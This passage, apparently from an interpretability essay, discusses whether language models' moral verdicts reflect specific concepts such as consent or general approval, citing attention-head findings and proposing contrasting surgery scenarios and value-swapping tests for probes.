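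General approval, rather than the concept a model names, may well produce its verdict. Liga and colleagues located the *attention heads* (parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words) with the most influence on moral answers in 14 models. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the same heads accounted for an equal share of the effect when the models judged prudence, manners, taste or evidence. Information specific to morality had a small additional effect. Removing or exchanging it weakened the moral verdict by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies often omitted comparisons with other domains, which could reveal this kind of overlap.

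The stories should therefore include cases in which an act is permitted without consent and cases in which it is forbidden despite consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency without her consent, while an unlicensed surgeon may not operate even if the patient consents. A probe for consent should score the second case higher, whereas a probe for approval would score the first higher.

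Swapping values can also test whether the ground for consent stops mattering once consent is settled, as consistent linking requires. For example, one patient might consent by signing a form and another by nodding. If the direction represents consent itself, copying its value from the first patient's story into the second's should not change any of the model's answers.

A probe that detects consent in contract cases might fail in medical cases because the model represents consent separately in each field. The model's answers could still be consistent, just as Ross's tribe could apply its rules correctly without the word "tû-tû".
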